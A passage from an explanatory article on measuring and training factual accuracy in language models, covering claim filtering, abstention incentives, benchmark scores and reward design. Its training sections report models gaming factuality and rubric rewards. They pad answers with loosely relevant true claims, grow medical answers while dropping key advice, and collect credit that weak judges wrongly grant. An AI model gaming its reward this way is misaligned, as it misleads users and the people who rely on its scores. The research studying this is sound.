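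GPT-4's original biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, for example, describes his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian. The filtered version is accurate but much less informative, giving only his years of birth and death and the fact that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia.

Stricter guarantees remove far more claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the method to questions that may take several searches, using two models and three sets of questions. With a 90% guarantee, the filter kept between 20% and 60% of the claims. With a 95% guarantee, it kept between 4% and 31%, and on the worst combination of model and question set, fewer than one in ten answers had any claims left.

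Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, let the model decide whether to search again. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the much older Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results with a promise of 95%. The last two columns are approximate because they come from multiplying published averages.

| | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Fully supported, counting empty answers | Fully supported and not empty |
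|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 98% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 98% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 98% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 97% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 98% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 97% | 57% |

Without filtering, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions were fully supported. Filtering raised that figure to 98% if empty answers count as supported, but the share of questions with a non-empty supported answer fell from 65% to about 15%. The filter must have completely deleted a fully supported answer for at least 48% of the questions.

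A better filter would probably lose much less. With only 30 practice questions and a 95% guarantee, the method has to use the highest of the 30 cutoffs, so one false claim with a high score can remove most of the answers. The confidence score was also crude because it measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved passages, and a false claim can closely resemble a passage that contradicts it. Rehman and Yeh used only 60 questions per test, and each model judged whether its own claims had support.

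The share of claims kept isn't a recall score either, because it treats all claims as equally useful. Counting how often a claim recurs in other answers probably favors obvious claims. "Ibuprofen relieves pain" would appear in all five extra answers, while a warning about asthma might appear in only one or two, so the filter would delete the warning first.

### Leaving questions unanswered

When a filter removes every claim from an answer, the result is an abstention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models abstain too rarely because most tests reward guessing. These tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial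 credit for expressing uncertainty.

Recall rewards guessing for the same reason, since it treats a wrong statement about a reference fact like an omission.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the question, how many points it will lose for an error. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. The rule for the six claims is the same, with a penalty of 2.

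Their theory treats a response as either right or wrong. They suggest counting a biography with at least one falsehood as an error, but note that it would be natural to consider how many errors there are. Otherwise, a long biography with one wrong date would count the same as one that is entirely made up.

In the *Nature* follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining. They gave four models the 4,326 short questions in SimpleQA. In one condition, the model answered each question once. In the other, it answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

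| | Right, answering once | Wrong, answering once | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check avoided roughly two to four wrong answers for each right answer it lost. Most people would accept that exchange, but the check lowered all four models' accuracy, the usual headline score. A developer judging it by accuracy alone would reject it.

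The models also abstained more when the penalty given in the question was higher, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The six-claim example assumes a model can accurately estimate its chances of being right, but these models were badly overconfident.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark that does penalize wrong answers. The current version has 3,000 questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering, and models must answer without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. The answers are short, so the scores don't measure how much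 a long answer covers, but they do show how differently current models handle doubt.

In autumn 2026, before Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on it, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which means 22% of its answers were wrong.

The page also gives a hallucination rate, defined as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Carbon's rate was 11%, which, together with its net score, implies about 59% right, 5% wrong, and 37% unanswered or only partly answered. Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. It is the better model only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

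Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Since Argon wasn't among the top three by net score, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In an earlier listing by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

### Doing better on both

A model gives more right answers and more wrong ones when it becomes more willing to answer, and fewer of both when it becomes less willing. Claude Opus 4.8 followed this pattern on GAMUT, where it met fewer checks than its predecessor but also contradicted fewer. A model that knows more can give more right answers without giving more wrong ones.

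Suppose the model with six possible claims runs a search that makes two of them more likely to be true, raising one from 0.6 to 0.95 and the other from 0.4 to 0.9. Under the +1/−2 rule, it should now state five claims instead of three. The expected number of true claims rises from 2.65 to 4.5, and precision rises slightly, from 0.88 to 0.90.

AA-Omniscience offers some evidence that real models have improved in this way. When it launched in November 2025, even the leading models scored only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro then took first place with 13 points, when only four of the 40 tested models scored above zero.

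More abstention can't explain all of the rise from 13 to 54. With a net score of 13, Gemini 3 Pro can have answered at most 56.5% of the questions correctly, because otherwise its right and wrong answers would add up to more than 100%. Carbon answered about 59% correctly and only about 5% incorrectly, on a harder set, since Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. The leading models of 2026 seem to have more factual knowledge and to guess less.

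There is less evidence for long answers. On HalluHard's legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with more reasoning effort made more checkable claims at almost the same hallucination rate, though it used more computation. In OpenAI's GPT-5 charts, hallucination rates were much lower with web browsing, but the charts don't include claim counts, so some of the difference could come from shorter or more cautious answers.

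Most benchmarks compare systems at a single answer length, which can't distinguish a better-informed model from a more cautious one. One way to separate the two effects is to compare systems at several lengths. If one system has higher precision than another at every number of true claims, it is better for any reader who cares only about precision and the number of true claims. If one is more precise in short answers and the other in long ones, the choice depends on how much the reader minds errors.

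Search doesn't remove the trade-off. Tu and colleagues still found limitations in long answers when models could use retrieved documents, and Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading rewards guessing when a search fails. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions can't be answered, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

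## What happens when models are trained on these scores?

A test that rewards guessing can encourage models to guess, but a score affects behaviour much more directly when developers train a model on it. A one-sided score used only to compare finished models may rank them badly, but it doesn't change their answers. Training a model on that score makes anything that raises it more common in the model's answers.

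Researchers train models on factuality scores in two main ways. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a metric ranks pairs of answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to write the better answer and less likely to write the worse one. The pairs usually exist before training starts. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. Most of the recent studies use a version called GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Because the model keeps writing new answers, it has many chances to find a style that raises the score without improving the answers.

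Suppose the two ibuprofen answers form a training pair. Answer A scores higher on precision, so training on precision pushes the model towards short, safe answers that omit the ulcer warning. Training on recall pushes it towards long answers, even when they contain errors, because Answer B scores higher on recall.

### Early training on ranked pairs

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used FActScore to rank answers from a small Llama model. The training data included ten short biographies of each of 296 people, which gave up to 45 pairs of biographies per person. A second version needed no outside source. It turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as a confidence score.

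The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama-2 7B.

| | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical answers: correct | Medical answers: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Ranked by FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Ranked by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training on precision doesn't always make a model say less. When trained with FActScore, the model made more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones. The training answers were all short paragraphs, so shortening them may not have raised the score much. Human fact-checkers confirmed the improvement on a related model, whose accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85%. The answers also changed in ways that FActScore doesn't measure. They became less conversational, and some biographies no longer followed the order of the person's life.

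*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trained a larger model, Llama-2 70B, on general instructions. It compared training on pairs ranked by helpfulness, pairs ranked by factual precision, and a mixture of the two. The win rate below is the share of general instructions on which a judge model preferred a model's answer to the helpfulness-trained model's.

| | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography | FActScore | Win rate |
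|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Helpfulness pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| Both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | 51.7% |

Helpfulness training made biographies 22% longer and added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 incorrect ones, so 30% of the net increase in claims was correct. Factuality training made biographies 5% shorter, with fewer claims of both kinds. The full FLAME method also changed an earlier stage of training. Its model made 25.9 correct claims and 28.5 incorrect ones, which is more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones than with helpfulness training alone.

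An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests a risk in rewarding recall. They trained a smaller Llama model on pairs of biographies in which the preferred one came from a system with access to retrieved documents. The preferred biographies were more accurate, but training on them raised the number of incorrect claims the model made from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. This is probably because they contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to include that kind of detail and had to make it up.

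Gains on biographies may also fail to carry over to other questions. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on biography pairs with several DPO-like methods. Nearly all of them raised the model's FActScore on biographies, but nearly all did poorly on other kinds of questions.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, from researchers at Meta, moved from ranked pairs to online reinforcement learning. This required a faster metric, so the team ran VeriScore's steps in parallel and cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

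The paper warns that a model rewarded only for precision can learn to write much shorter answers, and that rewarding detail as well can make it wander off topic. In an early experiment, the team asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, offered no details, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. (Wildes is best known for defending John Lennon against deportation.)

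The proposed reward therefore has three parts. If an answer has $T$ claims, $F$ of them supported, its reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

The first part is close to precision. The extra 1 prevents division by zero and also discourages very short answers, since one true claim scores 0.5 and twenty score 0.95. The second part rewards detail, though each additional true claim adds less than the one before. $W$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise.

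The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is based on GPT-4o's comparisons of the trained models' answers with the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
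| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers here, despite the paper's warning. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, and unsupported claims fell by more than half. But GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more than half the time, apparently because some of the new claims were barely relevant to the question.

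Adding a small reward for detail raised precision to 74.5% and supported claims to 38.3, but lowered the win rate further, to 36.9%. The researchers found that the answers contained more general statements that were true but not very relevant. A rough calculation from these averages puts this model first on F1@32, although it had the lowest win rate when GPT-4o judged the answers.

The formula explains why such statements tend to raise the reward. Suppose an answer has 30 supported claims out of 44. Without the detail term, adding one more claim raises the expected reward if the claim has more than a 67% chance of being true. With the detail term at λ = 0.1, the threshold is 58%. A general remark about immigration law easily exceeds both thresholds, while a specific fact about an obscure lawyer may not.

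The paper's main model was trained with rewards for precision and relevance but not for detail. Its hallucination rate was 31.9%, compared with 55.0% for the original model, and it made 23% more supported claims. GPT-4o preferred its answers 54.4% of the time. The DPO model reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but its answers were preferred only 37.8% of the time. The DPO pairs were ranked by precision without a relevance term, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two training methods.

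The largest gains came on Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, where supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. The model had no search tool, and the training was not designed to teach it new facts. It may have started to use knowledge it already had, but some of the added claims were probably general statements. Its win rate on these questions was 47.1%.

### Rewarding what the model already knows

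The failed FLAME experiment suggests that a reward for coverage should include only facts the model knows. Li and colleagues at Baidu designed their training method, KLCF, around this idea. Li and colleagues prepare it as follows:

1. The untrained model answers each question eight times.
2. A program extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become a checklist for that question. For the 14-billion-parameter model, a checklist had about 11 facts on average.
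4. A small "truthfulness" model learns from the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is reliable.

During training, an answer earns a recall reward for the share of the checklist it covers. It earns a precision reward for the share it gets right among the checklist facts it addresses. The truthfulness model scores every claim, including those outside the checklist, and the average score is a third reward. This penalizes claims that probably go beyond what the original model reliably knew. The best version gives the truthfulness reward half the weight and the other two a quarter each. Training also uses smaller reward terms for general quality, format and excessive length.

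The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is the HalluLens test based on Wikipedia pages. Recall here is Recall@K, the recall used in F1@K. The last column gives the share of LongFact comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

| Reward | LongWiki: precision | Recall@32 | F1@32 | LongFact: precision | Recall@64 | F1@64 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
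| Untrained model | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.511 | 0.685 | 0.614 | 0.637 | |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.508 | 0.672 | 0.729 | 0.695 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.422 | 0.793 | 0.633 | 0.685 | 36.8% |
| Combined | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 94.6% |

Training with only the truthfulness reward raised LongWiki precision by 29 points and lowered recall by the same amount. Training with only the checklist rewards raised recall but slightly lowered precision. Training with the combined reward improved both measures on both benchmarks.

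But Recall@K only counts true claims, so these results don't show that the checklist taught the model to cover more important facts. A simpler reward, FActScore plus the number of claims, did almost as well in a separate comparison that started from a different version of the model. Its F1@64 on LongFact was 0.685, compared with 0.692 for KLCF. But with GPT-4.1 as the judge, KLCF had a win rate of 79.3% against the starting model, compared with 70.3% for the simpler reward.

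Some of the other published figures need checking. An average F1 can't be higher than the midpoint between average precision and average recall if all three cover the same answers. For a model trained only on FActScore, the paper gives a LongWiki precision of 0.473 and a recall of 0.532, which have a midpoint of 0.5025, but an F1 of 0.538. The rows in the table above don't have this problem.

The win rates also need careful interpretation. The checklist-only model won 95% of comparisons on LongFact even though its precision was slightly lower than the untrained model's. GPT-4.1's instructions included both factuality and comprehensiveness, but comprehensiveness seems to have affected its choices far more.

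### Training on rubrics

*From Refuse to Richness* tests the effect of one-sided rewards most directly, because it trains the same model on the same questions and changes only the reward. One reward gives a point if every factual sentence in the answer has support. Another measures coverage of a rubric written for the question. A combined reward weights support at 50%, rubric coverage at 40%, and a comparison with the original model's answer at 10%.

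| | Qwen3-4B: fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

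Both models wrote less when the reward measured only support, and far more when it measured only coverage. In early runs with the support reward, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. The effects extended beyond factual questions to creative writing, where Qwen's win rate fell from 20.8% to 10.8% with the support reward but rose to 37.6% with the rubric reward.

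Other studies in 2026 found similar padding. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical rubrics with an ordinary coverage reward. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, while the average answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. The share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. A judge that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 3.1% of the time. Training capped answers at 2,000 tokens, roughly 9,000 characters of English, so they might have grown longer without the cap.

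Padding can also hide the main point. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and then graded it on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on the doctors' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model replied to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

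The same study edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases to measure how each change affected the reward. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore raise its reward by dropping the key advice and mentioning one more test or drug.

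Cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the doctors' criteria unchanged, so length wasn't the whole problem. Two judges without rubrics preferred the trained model for dialogue and creative writing, so rubric training didn't do damage everywhere.

Models trained with a less accurate judge get more credit they haven't earned. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models recheck each criterion that the trained model had newly earned credit for. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward on medical questions, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical mistake was to give full credit when an answer met half of a criterion, such as warning about ulcers when the criterion also required mentioning kidney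 disease.

Even with the better judge, the strong models preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a better judge can't make up for a rubric that omits important kinds of failure.

### Can a combined reward still be gamed?

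Ryu and colleagues tried to fix the padding with a reward called FORK, the F-score of rubric coverage and precision. Precision here is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Each rubric item has one point of credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it, so if ten sentences repeat the ulcer warning, each gets a tenth of a point. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that a judge sets for the answer.

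With equal weights, FORK kept most of the gain in coverage (32.5%) and raised precision to 53.2%. Its answers averaged 3,533 characters, and the judge without a rubric preferred them to the original model's 68.0% of the time. Simply adding two rubric items, one against unnecessary content and one against errors, gave a win rate of 4.3%. Replacing FORK's harmonic mean with an ordinary average lowered coverage to 26.2%, because high precision could then make up for low coverage.

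Combined rewards can work much better than one-sided ones, but each still measures something poorly or not at all. FORK counts sentences, so a model might gain by packing several rubric items into one long sentence. It also treats a true and useful fact as unnecessary if the rubric doesn't mention it. If the pharmacist had forgotten asthma, a sentence warning about it would lower the reward. Errors can also get through, because a language model decides whether each sentence is correct. In a test on 40 answers, these verdicts correlated at 0.70 with the majority verdict of three stronger models.

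The combined reward in *From Refuse to Richness* has a different weakness. An answer with one unsupported sentence loses all its credit for support, so adding more brings no further penalty. After training, 73% of Qwen's answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence. In those answers, the model could raise its reward by guessing at more rubric items, and the judge comparing answers had instructions not to focus on factuality.

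Li and colleagues' method makes its checklist from eight of the untrained model's answers, so a fact that all eight omit earns no recall reward. Other lists made from models' answers have the same gap. The truthfulness reward is an average over claims, so easy true statements can raise it just as they raise precision. The length penalty limits this but doesn't remove it.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the results depended on how the three parts of the reward were weighted. With the weight on detail (λ) set to 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original and was far more precise, but its win rate was 45.7%. The reward still included relevance, but the model could increase its reward more by adding detail. With a smaller λ, the win rate stayed above 50%. However, GPT-4o judged these win rates, and the study had no human evaluation.

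A more drastic approach stops easy criteria from making up for a missed important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised coverage to 35.0 and the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, compared with 26.0 for ordinary rubric training. The untrained model still scored much higher on the doctors' criteria, at 54.1.
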